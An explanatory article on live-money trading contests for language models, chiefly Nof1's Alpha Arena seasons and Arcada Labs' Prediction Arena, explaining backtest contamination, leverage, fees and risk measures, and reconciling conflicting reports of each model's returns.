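# Live trading competitions that give language models real money

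## What the competitions are and how to read their results

In a live trading competition for language models, an organiser gives several models equal sums of money, usually $10,000 each, and lets each one trade in a financial market without human help. A language model reads and writes text, so it needs software to place its orders. The software collects prices, puts them into a written prompt with the state of the account, and passes the order that the model writes to an exchange. The software, prompt, data, tools and rules make up the harness, and a model connected to a harness is a trading agent. Contestants normally share the same harness, and a public leaderboard shows the current value of each account. Since October 2025, organisers have run these competitions in cryptocurrencies, in contracts that follow share prices, and in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if a stated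 event happens and nothing if it does not.

The startup Nof1 runs a contest named Alpha Arena, and Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how trading worked in the first season. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model its cash balance and open positions, along with recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators (figures that traders compute from past prices) for six cryptocurrencies, but no news. The model could buy, sell short, hold or close a position. With each order it had to give a size, a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan with the prices at which it would take its profit or cut its loss. It saw no history of its earlier decisions beyond the positions still open. Prediction Arena, a contest from the company Arcada Labs, has longer cycles of 15 to 45 minutes, in which a model can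 search the web and keep notes for later cycles (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Arena*).

Nof1 wanted to know whether a language model with little guidance and no special training could trade systematically from numbers alone. It also hoped to reveal the models' default habits and to draw AI research away from exam-like tests whose answers end up in training data. The organisers of Prediction Arena wanted to test forecasting ability. Prices in a prediction market reflect the crowd's estimate of an event's likelihood, so a model can expect to profit only where its estimate is better. Some organisers also have commercial motives. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that many organisers are individuals or startups who use the contests to launch other products, and that Nof1's business is a system that retail traders use to build AI trading agents.

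### Why tests on past prices mislead

The standard test of a trading strategy is a backtest, in which a researcher runs the strategy on past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Backtests are inexpensive to run and can cover decades. Their results are misleading when the strategy's decisions use information that only became available later, an error known as lookahead bias. With conventional strategies, this information enters through the data, for example when a researcher uses revised company accounts instead of the figures investors had at the time.

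Language models add another leak, because their training text includes the history on which researchers want to test them. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on text about that month. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) examined this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. The model could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on certain dates. When told to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that limit and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction had no effect. For quarters that its training data did not cover, it was right 40% of the time.

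Hiding names and dates did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o identified the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year from the transcript of a call with investors in which all names, numbers, places and dates were masked. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors also argue formally that once any model has seen an outcome, a correct forecast of it is equally consistent with skill and with memory, and nobody can tell the two apart from the output.

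The distortion in trading returns can be large. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agent systems, all running on GPT-4o, by having them trade Nasdaq-100 shares in two half-years, one in 2021, inside the training data, and one in 2024, after it. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both, 13.79% and 13.35%, yet the agents' total returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later period. Two half-years are a limited comparison, since markets with the same overall return can differ in other ways. Still, *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) also found a drop, with standard models losing more than 15 percentage points of excess return after the period covered by their training data.

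Testing a model only on dates after its training data ends avoids contamination, but *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) notes that these periods are too short for reliable statistics. The paper's partial solution for longer, contaminated periods is to find a prompt that makes a model recall what happened to a share, and then weaken the influence of that recall on its trading decision. Across eleven models, this correction raised the correlation between rankings in a 2010–2020 backtest and rankings in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85. The correlation was already fairly high without it, which suggests that memory inflates the models' returns more than it changes their ranking.

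Information from after the cutoff can also leak in through web search. In *Investor's Last Exam*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a Tesla task with a March 2026 cutoff. The model restricted its search to pages from before the cutoff but still retrieved a July source with second-quarter car deliveries. A date filter checks the date attached to a page, but the text may be newer.

### What live prices and real money add

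Paper trading uses simulated orders and funds but live prices. This removes lookahead bias, because no training data contains future prices. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), for instance, 21 models managed simulated portfolios for 50 days using live prices and news.

A simulation has to estimate the fill, the price at which an order would have gone through. On a real exchange, somebody must take the other side, and the price may move between decision and execution, a difference traders call slippage. The trader on the other side may also have better information than the model, in which case the order fills promptly and then loses money. This is called adverse selection. Nof1 cited these execution problems, real fees and a record that outsiders can check as reasons for using real capital. It chose Hyperliquid, a decentralised crypto exchange, partly because anyone can confirm there that a reported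 trade took place.

For accounts of $10,000, the difference between paper and real trading is probably modest in busy markets. Zhang et al. consider their agents' positions too small to influence prices, and a carefully built simulator can apply the same fees as the exchange. The difference can be larger for thinly traded contracts, since the quoted price may hold only for a small order.

Unlike a backtest, a live test cannot be repeated over the same weeks. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) treats this as a reproducibility crisis, and adds that language models make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even under settings meant to make their output repeatable. A single live run is therefore a poor sample of what a model does, whether or not it trades real money.

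A model also does not have "real stakes" in the way a person does. The organiser owns the money, and the model neither keeps the profits nor bears the losses. An agent in Prediction Arena cannot add capital, borrow, or move funds to another account. A model in Alpha Arena receives its balance as figures in a prompt, which would look the same in a simulation. Real funds change how orders execute, but they need not change the model's motive, so far as it has one, because that comes from its training and its prompt. Nof1's prompt set a single goal, to maximise profit.

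### Perpetual futures, leverage and the measures of risk

The models in Alpha Arena trade perpetual futures. A future lets a trader gain or lose from changes in an asset's price without owning the asset, and a perpetual future has no expiry date, unlike an ordinary one. A long position makes money when the price rises, and a short position makes money when it falls. Perpetual futures had long traded on offshore crypto markets. The US regulator approved the first one for a US exchange only on May 29, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts* (2026).

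Perpetual futures rely on funding payments to keep their price close to that of the asset, whereas an ordinary future must converge on the asset's price by the day it expires. When a perpetual trades above the spot price (the price of the asset itself), holders of long positions pay holders of short ones, which rewards traders for selling the contract and narrows the gap. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (2022) gives eight hours as the typical interval between payments. According to Hyperliquid's *Funding*, the exchange keeps none of this money, and the rate includes a fixed component of 0.01% every eight hours in favour of the short side.

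Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader with $1,000 who opens a long position at 10 times leverage controls $10,000 worth of a coin. If the price rises 3%, the trader gains $300, which is 30% of their own money, and if it falls 3%, they lose the same amount. With a short position, the trader gains when the price falls and loses when it rises.

Fees reduce the gain and increase the loss. Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists a base rate of 0.045% for an order that trades immediately against one already waiting, and the rate applies to the whole $10,000. Opening costs $4.50 and closing costs about the same, so the gain comes to roughly $291 and the loss to $309. The $9 in fees is 0.9% of the trader's $1,000, and twenty such trades in a flat market would use up about $180. The fixed component of funding alone would cost the long side another $3 a day.

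After a 3% fall the position is still open, with about $700 backing it. The exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, a position when the money backing it drops below a minimum. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives this minimum as 1.25% of the position's value for assets that allow the highest leverage, 40 times. By the exchange's formula, ignoring fees and funding, the long position in the example would be liquidated after a fall of about 8.9%, with about $114 of the $1,000 left. At 20 times leverage, a 3.8% fall is enough. The result therefore depends on how the price moves along the way as well as where it ends. If a coin drops 9% overnight and recovers by morning, someone who owns the coin has lost nothing, but the leveraged trader has lost most of the stake and no longer holds the position.

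Organisers also report drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its highest point to a later low, because the final balance doesn't show how far the account fell along the way. An account that climbs from $10,000 to $14,000 and then sinks to $9,800 ends only 2% down but has had a drawdown of 30%.

The Sharpe ratio sets the return against the bumpiness of the ride:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility of returns

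The risk-free rate is what the money would earn in something like short-term government debt, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. Leverage scales volatility and the return above the risk-free rate in roughly the same proportion, so a model that doubles all its bets may double its profit in a good fortnight but leave its Sharpe ratio about the same. Nof1 showed each model its current ratio at every call to discourage risk-taking.

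### Exposure, edge and chance

A gain can come from market exposure, from edge or from chance. Market exposure is the part of a return that comes from being long or short while the whole market moves. Edge, which traders also call alpha, is an expected profit after costs that exposure does not explain. Chance is the rest, the part that there is no reason to expect again. As a rough sum:

return = (average exposure × market return) + edge + chance

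Suppose crypto prices rise 10% during a contest, and one model holds long positions worth twice its account on average. That exposure alone would earn it about 20%, so if it finishes up 24%, edge and chance together account for only 4 points. Suppose a rival breaks even while holding short positions worth half its account. Its exposure should have lost it 5%, so it did 5 points better than its exposure would predict. By that measure it beat the first model, even though it ranks far lower on the leaderboard.

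The sum has a weakness, because choosing the right exposure can itself be a skill. A model that went long because it correctly foresaw the rise deserves some credit, but results from one rising market cannot distinguish it from a model that always goes long. Telling them apart requires results from a falling market or from several changes of direction.

Most contracts in prediction markets don't rise together, so market exposure matters less there. Zhang and his co-authors argue that being right about a contract bought at $0.20 is much stronger evidence of skill than being right about one bought at $0.99, since the crowd thought the event unlikely. This holds only over many contracts, because if the crowd's 20% estimate is accurate, about one in five such purchases will pay off even without skill.

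To check for exposure, researchers can compare an account's return with the return from holding the same assets over the same days. To check for chance, they can compare it with the results of a trader that acts at random. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues found that almost no published agent beat a random baseline in the period after its model's training data ended. More independent bets and more runs of the same model reduce the influence of chance, and paper trading on live prices is a cheap way to get both. An edge should persist in new periods and new markets. A model with a habit may keep favoring long positions or trading constantly, whether or not this makes money. To find out whether such a habit comes from the model or the harness, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed.

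## Alpha Arena: real money in crypto and stock-linked contracts

Alpha Arena has had two seasons so far. In Season 1, six models traded cryptocurrency perpetuals for 17 days in October and November 2025. In Season 1.5, which ran for two weeks from late November, eight models traded contracts that follow the prices of US technology shares. Most accounts lost money in both seasons. The reported final figures vary, with the most successful account's gain ranging from about 35% to about 67%.

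### The rules of Season 1

The contestants were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Nof1 gave them no extra training for the task. It used the highest available reasoning setting for every model except Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner.

Reports differ by a day on when the season started and ended, apparently because of time zones. According to a prompt in a log that Nof1 published, trading had been running for 2,399 minutes when the prompt was sent to Claude at 10:10 a.m. New York time on October 19. That puts the start at about 6:11 p.m. on October 17 in New York, when it was already October 18 in Moscow and Beijing. The season closed at 5 p.m. New York time on November 3.

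The models could trade perpetual futures on six coins: Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and XRP. Crypto suited the organisers because its markets never close, so they could watch the models' decisions at all hours. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both seasons, gives the leverage limit as 20 times. Nof1 allowed leverage because most Hyperliquid traders use it, and because larger gains and losses would give quicker feedback and stress-test the models' risk management.

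Each call to a model combined a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt was identical for all six models and covered expected fees, position sizing and the answer format. Nof1 kept it private. The user prompt, which anyone could read on the contest's website, contained the numbers.

For each coin, the user prompt began with the current price and three technical indicators. The exponential moving average averages past prices, giving the most recent ones more weight. The MACD is the gap between a fast and a slow moving average, and is positive when prices have lately been rising. The RSI compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, and traders conventionally call a coin overbought above 70 and oversold below 30. The prompt then listed the last ten values of the price and each indicator at three-minute intervals, covering about half an hour. A second set of figures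 at four-hour intervals covered a longer period and included trading volume and the usual size of price swings. The prompt also included the funding rate and the open interest, which is the total size of all contracts traders currently hold.

After the market data, the prompt gave the state of the account and a record of each open position, with its entry price, liquidation price, current profit or loss and exit plan. These records were the model's only link to its earlier decisions. They left out the justification it had written when it bought, and they disappeared when the position closed. After closing a Dogecoin position at a loss, a model would see a lower balance in its next prompt but not which trade had caused it, and could open the same position again.

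A model set the leverage for each position when opening it. After that, it could not enlarge or reduce the position, only keep it or close it entirely.

The exchange could act automatically on the exit plan's profit target and stop loss because both were prices. The plan also had to include an invalidation condition, a sentence describing what would prove the trade wrong, such as Bitcoin falling below $105,000 for a bet on XRP. The exchange could not act on a condition written in words, so the model had to check it against the new data at every call and close the position itself.

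Nof1 arrived at these rules by trial and error. In early test runs, the models traded constantly for tiny gains, and fees consumed the profits. Nof1 then changed the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions. It also added leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's confidence score. These changes partly explain the large bets in Season 1. Nof1 observed that confidence scores appeared unrelated to how well a model traded, so a model that habitually reported high confidence would bet more without choosing better trades.

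Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, acknowledged that the test was deliberately hard. He said that language models handle series of numbers poorly, yet numbers were all that the contestants received, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). Ross wrote in *Zero alpha*, a critical analysis of the contest, that the idea looks a bit crazy at first sight, particularly to people who have built trading algorithms. A poor result in Season 1 is therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with news, a calculator or a record of their past trades. It is better evidence of whether they could follow simple risk rules without supervision, which was one of the things Nof1 wanted to find out.

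Nof1 published the models' crypto wallet addresses. Outside services such as Coinpilot let people copy the trades, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*.

### Claude's Bitcoin trade

Nof1 published the full record of one trade, which shows how the loop worked. At 10:10 on October 19, Claude's account was worth $10,258.87. Its only position was a $12,387 long in XRP with an unrealized profit of $493, and it had $8,309 in available cash. Bitcoin was trading at $107,982.50.

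In its reasoning, Claude went through the coins one at a time. It noted that Bitcoin was above its short-term moving average with a positive MACD, that the RSI of 62.6 left room for a further rise, and that the four-hour RSI had recovered to 45 "from oversold". The lowest four-hour reading in the prompt was 35.8, so by the usual threshold of 30 Bitcoin had not been oversold during that period. Claude also did not mention two pieces of evidence against the trade in the prompt. On the four-hour scale, the price was well below the slower moving average of $110,571, a sign that the longer trend still pointed down. The prompt also listed current trading volume as 5.5 against an average of 5,047, a gap so wide that the two figures probably covered periods of different lengths.

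Claude then proposed to commit 40% of its available cash, or $3,323, at 20 times leverage, for a position of 0.62 Bitcoin. It set the target at $111,000 and the stop at $106,361, and gave a confidence score of 0.72. Its invalidation condition was a fall in the four-hour RSI to below 40.

The order went through at $108,026, which was $43.50 above the price in the prompt, and this slippage cost about $27 on 0.62 Bitcoin. The position was worth $66,976. Claude's order specified leverage of 20, meaning the position was 20 times the roughly $3,350 of collateral that the exchange set aside for it. The position was 6.5 times the size of the whole account, and this second ratio determines how much the account gains or loses when Bitcoin moves.

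| Bitcoin price | What happens there | Move from entry | Profit or loss before costs | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $111,000 | Profit target | +2.75% | +$1,844 | +18.0% |
| $108,026 | Entry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $106,361 | Stop loss | −1.54% | −$1,032 | −10.1% |
| $103,972 | Liquidation | −3.75% | −$2,513 | −24.5% |

The stop lay well above the liquidation price, so the exchange would liquidate the position only if the stop failed or the price jumped past it. Claude estimated its risk at $997, close to the $1,032 in the table. However, Bitcoin regularly moves by 1.5% within a day, and a fall of that size would have cost the account a tenth of its value. Claude also held XRP, and its plan for that position depended on Bitcoin staying above $105,000, so both trades were likely to fail together. If both had hit their stops, the account would have lost about $2,120, or 21%.

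For a price that is equally likely to rise or fall at every step, the chance of reaching a target before a stop depends only on how far away the two are:

chance = distance to stop ÷ (distance to stop + distance to target) = 1,665 ÷ (1,665 + 2,974) ≈ 36%

At that success rate, trades like this one break even before costs because the wins, though rarer, are larger than the losses. Hyperliquid's base fee raises the break-even rate to about 38%. The trade's expected profit before costs was about $1,040 if Claude's confidence score of 0.72 was an estimate of the chance of success, and zero if the price was moving at random.

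The trade succeeded, which would have happened about a third of the time without any skill. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness called Claude 443 times, and each time the model left the Bitcoin position open. The last call before the exit, at 1:54 a.m. on October 20, listed a Bitcoin price of $110,857.50, which was $142.50 below the target. Claude's response mentioned how close the price was and again chose "hold". The exchange soon sold the position at the $111,000 target. After roughly $60 in fees and $10 in funding, the account made about $1,770. An investor who put the same $10,259 into Bitcoin without leverage would have made about $280.

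By that last call, the account had reached $12,295.93. Claude had also bought Ether, and its three long positions totaled $91,219, or 7.4 times the account. A 3% fall in all three coins would have cost $2,737, or 22% of the account, without triggering any of the stops. According to the leaderboard, Claude finished the season with $6,919, 44% less than the account was worth that night.

### How the accounts rose and fell

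Most of the accounts went from profit to loss when the market turned on about October 22, according to Sina. After a rally, Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports, Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by October 27, and Claude and Grok were also briefly in profit. GPT-5 and Gemini had losses for almost the whole season. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek's profit exceeded $13,000 at one point, which would put its account above $23,000.

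A week later, most of the gains were gone. Qwen ended with $12,232, about 39% below the $20,000 it had held on October 27, and DeepSeek ended with $10,489, at least 47% below its peak. If Nof1 had closed the contest on October 27, two of the six models would have finished with returns of about 100%. The order of the top two also depended on the closing date, since Azhang wrote that Qwen had only pulled ahead at the very end.

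The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,200 on the leaderboard, a loss of 28%. Gemini made 238 trades, Qwen 43 and Claude 38. Each model made roughly 10,000 decisions, one every two or three minutes for 17 days, so nearly all of Claude's and Qwen's decisions were "hold" or its equivalent.

Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, even though it traded far less often than Gemini, which paid $1,331. The exchange charges a percentage of a position's value, and Qwen took larger positions. If both paid Hyperliquid's base rate to open and close, Qwen's average position was about $43,000 and Gemini's about $6,000. Sina attributes Gemini's losses to constant trading costs combined with wrong guesses about direction. The wrong guesses accounted for more of the loss, since Gemini would still have lost about $4,340 of its $5,671 without fees.

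Protos also reports that only 25% to 30% of each model's trades made money. A trader who wins 30% of the time can still make a profit if the average win is more than 2.3 times the average loss. Qwen made a profit, so it must have had roughly this ratio or better. In Claude's Bitcoin trade, the target was only 1.8 times as far from the entry price as the stop. A model that made many trades like this and won 30% of them would lose about $170 per trade on average, before fees.

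### Two sets of final balances

Two sets of final balances have been published. Azhang posted one on the night the season ended, and ForkLog reproduced it. The other comes from the contest's leaderboard, which Sina reports in percentages and Protos in dollars. Their figures agree.

| Model | Leaderboard return | Leaderboard balance | Founder's balance | Leaderboard minus founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
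| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 | $12,231 | +$1 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 | $10,489 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 | $5,799 | +$1,120 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,469 | $4,208 | +$1,261 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 | $5,445 | −$1,116 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,733 | $4,126 | −$393 |

The total on the website's leaderboard is $873 higher than the total of the founder's figures, although ForkLog described the website's figures as even bleaker. The leaderboard shows worse results for Gemini and GPT-5 but better ones for Claude and Grok, and Grok and Gemini swap fourth and fifth place.

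Nof1 does not appear to have explained the difference, but the pattern suggests that the two sets of balances come from different moments. The balances of Qwen and DeepSeek match almost to the dollar, as they would if these models had already closed their positions and held only cash. The other four differ by hundreds of dollars in both directions, as they would if those models still held leveraged positions while prices moved. With a position seven times the size of the account, a price change of less than 3% is enough to produce Claude's difference of $1,120. Claude almost never sold short, so a rise in prices between the founder's snapshot and the final leaderboard would account for its higher balance. The same rise would have hurt Gemini and GPT-5 if they were short at the time. Whatever the explanation, the leaderboard figures are better to use because two publications report them independently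 and they cover every model.

Both versions support the same broad result: two models made money and four lost between about 30% and 63% of it.

### Season 1.5: shares, news and four sets of rules

After Season 1, Azhang said the next contest would test several prompts in parallel. He announced the start of Season 1.5 on November 19, 2025. A student research project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, divides the trading into a test phase from November 12, an official season from November 20 to December 3, and an extension to December 12 under the same rules.

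The contracts tracked the Nasdaq-100 index and the shares of Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Palantir. The models traded them on the trade.xyz platform. Sina cautions that liquidity and settlement there differ from those of an ordinary brokerage account.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max returned in the same versions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced their predecessors, and Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was added. The eighth contestant competed as a "mystery model", which Elon Musk later revealed was Grok 4.20, then an experimental version.

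Each model traded in four separate competitions, or modes, with $10,000 in each. That made 32 accounts and $320,000 in total. Descriptions of the modes differ in places, sometimes in ways that affect how to read the results.

New Baseline was the standard version. The models traded with market news and data, had a memory, and could reflect on past decisions and improve, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). This removed two of the main handicaps of Season 1, in which the models saw only numbers and had no record of closed trades. The hosts of Limitless, an AI podcast, said the models also received data on market sentiment.

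In Monk Mode, the instructions emphasised preserving capital. Sina reports that strict stop losses were also compulsory. If so, a smaller loss in this mode would not show that prompting a model to be cautious had made it so, because the stop losses themselves could have limited the loss.

In Situational Awareness, each model could see how its rivals were doing and where it ranked. The podcast's hosts say it could also see its rivals' trades, while the other descriptions mention only results and rankings. A model that sees trades can copy them, but rankings alone could also affect behaviour. ForkLog describes the task as earning more than the others, or losing less, which gives a model in last place a reason to take large risks, since it has little to lose by falling further behind.

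The sources disagree most about the Max Leverage mode. ForkLog writes that the models had to use high leverage in every trade, while Sina writes that the mode lifted the limit on leverage. Big losses would reveal a good deal about how much risk a model chooses to take if high leverage was optional, but little if it was required.

Running the same model in four modes at once was an improvement on Season 1. All four accounts faced the same prices, so market conditions cannot explain why one did better than another. But each model had only one account per mode, and Nof1 had already seen rankings vary from run to run in its tests. Nof1 would have needed several accounts for each model in each mode to measure the effect of the Monk Mode instructions.

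### Results of Season 1.5

Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, but their combined starting money of $320,000 shrank by about a third, or roughly $107,000. Business Standard reported that the best result came from Grok 4.20 in Situational Awareness, where it made 158 trades, about 11 a day. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt, about 100 a day.

The profits were concentrated in one model. AIgazine, an online magazine, reported that Grok 4.20's accounts held four of the top six places. If those are the same standings in which six accounts were profitable, all four of Grok 4.20's accounts made money, and only two of the other seven models' 28 accounts did. One of those two was probably GPT-5.1 in New Baseline, because the hosts of Limitless said only it and Grok 4.20 made money in that mode. The other models' accounts lost around 40% of their capital.

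The early standings did not point to this outcome. After the first day, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average profit of more than $500 per account, and its Max Leverage account had reached $11,743. DeepSeek had lost over $1,000 in the same mode.

Qwen and DeepSeek, the two winners of Season 1, did badly. AIgazine listed balances from shortly after December 3 that appear to be averages over the four modes: $8,912 for GPT-5.1, $6,382 for Kimi K2 Thinking, $5,953 for Qwen and $5,940 for DeepSeek. Qwen went from a 22% gain in Season 1 to a loss of about 40%, and DeepSeek went from a 5% gain to a loss of about 41%, although neither model had changed. GPT-5.1 lost 11% but still came second, whereas GPT-5 had finished last in Season 1.

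The two seasons differ in too many ways to show that Qwen and DeepSeek suit crypto but not shares, or that OpenAI improved its model's trading. Nof1 changed the market, data, memory and prompts together, and the prices of two particular weeks affected every result. Qwen won Season 1 with 43 trades but did not repeat that success in Season 1.5, where it made 1,418 trades in a single account.

Overall results did not improve with the extra information either. Two of six accounts made a profit in Season 1, and six of 32 did in Season 1.5. This comparison is also rough, because a quarter of the Season 1.5 accounts traded under rules that pushed them towards extreme leverage.

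SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, said in a May 2026 press release that six of 32 results across Seasons 1 and 1.5 were profitable. Those figures cover only Season 1.5. Over both seasons, eight of 38 accounts made a profit.

### How much Grok 4.20 won

Published figures for Grok 4.20's return range from 11% to 67%. Some are for one account and others are the average of four, and they use balances from different days.

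| Return | Balance per $10,000 | What it appears to cover | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.39% | $11,139 | Average of four modes, after December 3 | AIgazine |
| 12.11% | $11,211 | Average of four modes, end of the official season | Sina, AIgazine |
| 34.59% | $13,459 | Situational Awareness only | Sina, AIgazine |
| 46.73% | $14,673 | Best single account, on the "final leaderboard" | AIgazine |
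| 66.56% | $16,656 | Situational Awareness only, "end of season" | Limitless |

The two lowest figures are easy to reconcile because the models kept trading after the official close on December 3, so their balances continued to change. AIgazine presented the $11,139 as further progress by Grok 4.20, but a return of 12.11% corresponds to $11,211, so the average had fallen by $72.

The three higher figures for the Situational Awareness account's final result conflict. Sina gives 34.59% for the season, AIgazine's report on the final leaderboard gives $14,673, and the podcast gives the highest figure, $16,656.

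The four accounts' average return of 12.11% means their returns add up to 48.44%. If the Situational Awareness account made 34.59%, the other three averaged 4.6%. If it made 46.73%, they averaged only 0.6%. If it made 66.56%, they must have lost an average of 6%, which does not fit with the evidence that all four were profitable. The podcast's figure of 66.56% therefore probably dates from after the official close. It may also be a mistake, since the hosts misremembered other facts, including the number of models in Season 1 and Grok 4's finishing place. Both 34.59% and 46.73% remain possible. AIgazine reported that the account had climbed from about 12% to nearly 35% in ten days, so readings taken a day or two apart could easily differ by that much.

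People outside Nof1 bet on which model would win the season. Struct lists a prediction market with 199 traders, and its rules named as winner the model with the highest account value on Nof1's leaderboard when the season ended. Many reports of Grok 4.20's win leave out which account they mean and when its value was measured, both of which a rule like this has to specify.

The 12.11% return is the most informative figure for judging Grok 4.20 because it covers all $40,000 that Nof1 gave the model. The profit was about $4,840. The result in Situational Awareness is the highest of 32, and the best of 32 accounts, picked out afterwards, will nearly always look impressive. It is also unclear whether seeing the rankings helped. Sina notes that the experiment cannot show whether Grok 4.20 traded so rarely in that mode because it could see its rivals or because of market conditions.

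### Season 2 has not begun

While Season 1 was still running, Nof1 wrote that it was close to finalising Season 2, but Season 1.5 came next instead. In May 2026, Business Standard reported that Nof1 was preparing Season 2, which would let the models search the web, think for longer, draw on more data and take several steps before each decision. On November 27, 2026, almost a year after Season 1.5 ended, Sina reported that Season 2 had not started.

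Nof1 has also raised money to develop its own models for financial markets. SUI Group says these models will compete in Season 2, and Sina expects them to be the main models tested. Their results would provide little evidence about the general-purpose models used in the first two seasons, unless some of those also compete.

Nof1 also plans controls that the first two seasons lacked. Sina lists longer trading periods, comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, and tests that vary only how much reasoning a model does.

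## Prediction Arena: real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

In Prediction Arena, models bet on events instead of trading crypto or shares. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, six models traded with $10,000 each on Kalshi, a US exchange for such bets, and all six lost between 16% and 31% of it. On Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, the same models lost about 1% on average over a shorter period. Leverage strongly affected the results in Alpha Arena, but the agents in Prediction Arena could not borrow.

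### How a prediction contract makes or loses money

Suppose a trader pays a price p for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is q. The trader gains 1 − p if the event happens and loses p if it does not, so before costs:

expected profit = q × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × p = q − p

A $0.60 contract on an event with a 65% chance earns 5 cents on average. A trader who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy the opposite contract, which costs about $0.40 and pays $1 if the event does not happen.

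A high win rate doesn't show that a trader made money unless the prices are also known, because the break-even win rate equals the price. Someone who buys only at $0.90 and wins 88% of the time loses 2 cents per contract on average, while someone who buys only at $0.20 and wins 25% of the time makes 5 cents, a quarter of the stake.

Trading also costs money. A buyer pays the ask, the lowest price any seller will accept, and a seller receives the bid, the highest price any buyer will pay. The gap between them is often 2 to 5 cents, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model that buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 4% of its stake, even if its forecast was right. A trader who holds the contract until it settles, when the exchange pays out on the result, avoids the selling half of this cost. The six models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, and for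 most of the models these early exits lost money on average.

### The contest on Kalshi

On Kalshi, the models chose from a fixed list of 29 contract series covering finance, crypto, weather, politics, entertainment, sports and the AI industry. The prompt described two ways to make money: betting on an outcome and holding the contract until settlement, or trading on price movements and selling before settlement. Its instructions were to estimate a probability, calculate the expected profit after fees, and buy only if that profit was positive. It also listed recent results and summarized the patterns in each model's wins and losses.

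A model could put at most 15% of its account into one market. The organisers set this limit to prevent a single bet from ending a model's run, though they accepted that it might stop a model from betting more when it had good reason to be confident. Models could not place limit orders, which wait until the market reaches a chosen price, so they had to accept the price on offer.

The paper divides the 57 days into a first phase, up to February 14, and a second phase of 23 days. It gives returns for the first phase and for the whole period, and the second-phase return can be calculated from these. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had $9,280 after the first phase and $7,409 at the end, so it lost a further 20.2% in the second phase.

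| Model | Final balance | Total return | First phase | Second phase (derived) | Trades | Win rate on settled bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $8,398 | −16.0% | −7.2% | −9.5% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | $7,999 | −20.0% | −4.4% | −16.3% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | $7,950 | −20.5% | −11.9% | −9.8% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $7,409 | −25.9% | −7.2% | −20.2% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $6,950 | −30.5% | −25.3% | −7.0% | 664 | 28.8% |
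| Grok 4.1 Fast | $6,925 | −30.8% | −26.8% | −5.4% | 129 | 15.4% |

The six accounts lost $14,368 in 2,916 trades, an average of just under $5 per trade. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came first although it won fewer than a third of its settled bets.

Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, which carries a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that Kalshi counted 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one over a month in spring 2026. At that rate, the chance that six users picked at random would all lose money is about one in six. The profits go to professionals who buy data feeds and trade by computer. One of them, the former poker player Michael Boss, makes 60 trades a minute and revises his offers 30 times a second. The models in Prediction Arena acted every 15 to 45 minutes, using prices fetched at the start of each cycle. If news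 changed the true probability after that, faster traders would usually have taken the good offers before the models acted.

Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets. The contest included daily temperature contracts, which settle quickly and in large numbers, while a bet on an Oscar or an impeachment can stay open for months. Zhang and colleagues concede that the Kalshi contest was largely a test of weather forecasting. Language models are unlikely to have an edge there, since specialists with meteorological data can trade the same contracts.

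The amount of research a model did had no clear relation to its results. Claude used the most tokens (the units of text a model processes) per cycle and Grok 4.20 the fewest, yet Grok 4.20 lost less. This does not show that research is useless, because with only six models a correlation would have to be almost perfect to be distinguishable from chance. The paper ranks research quality among the causes of success, but that finding is circular because it measures quality by how well the research correlated with trading outcomes.

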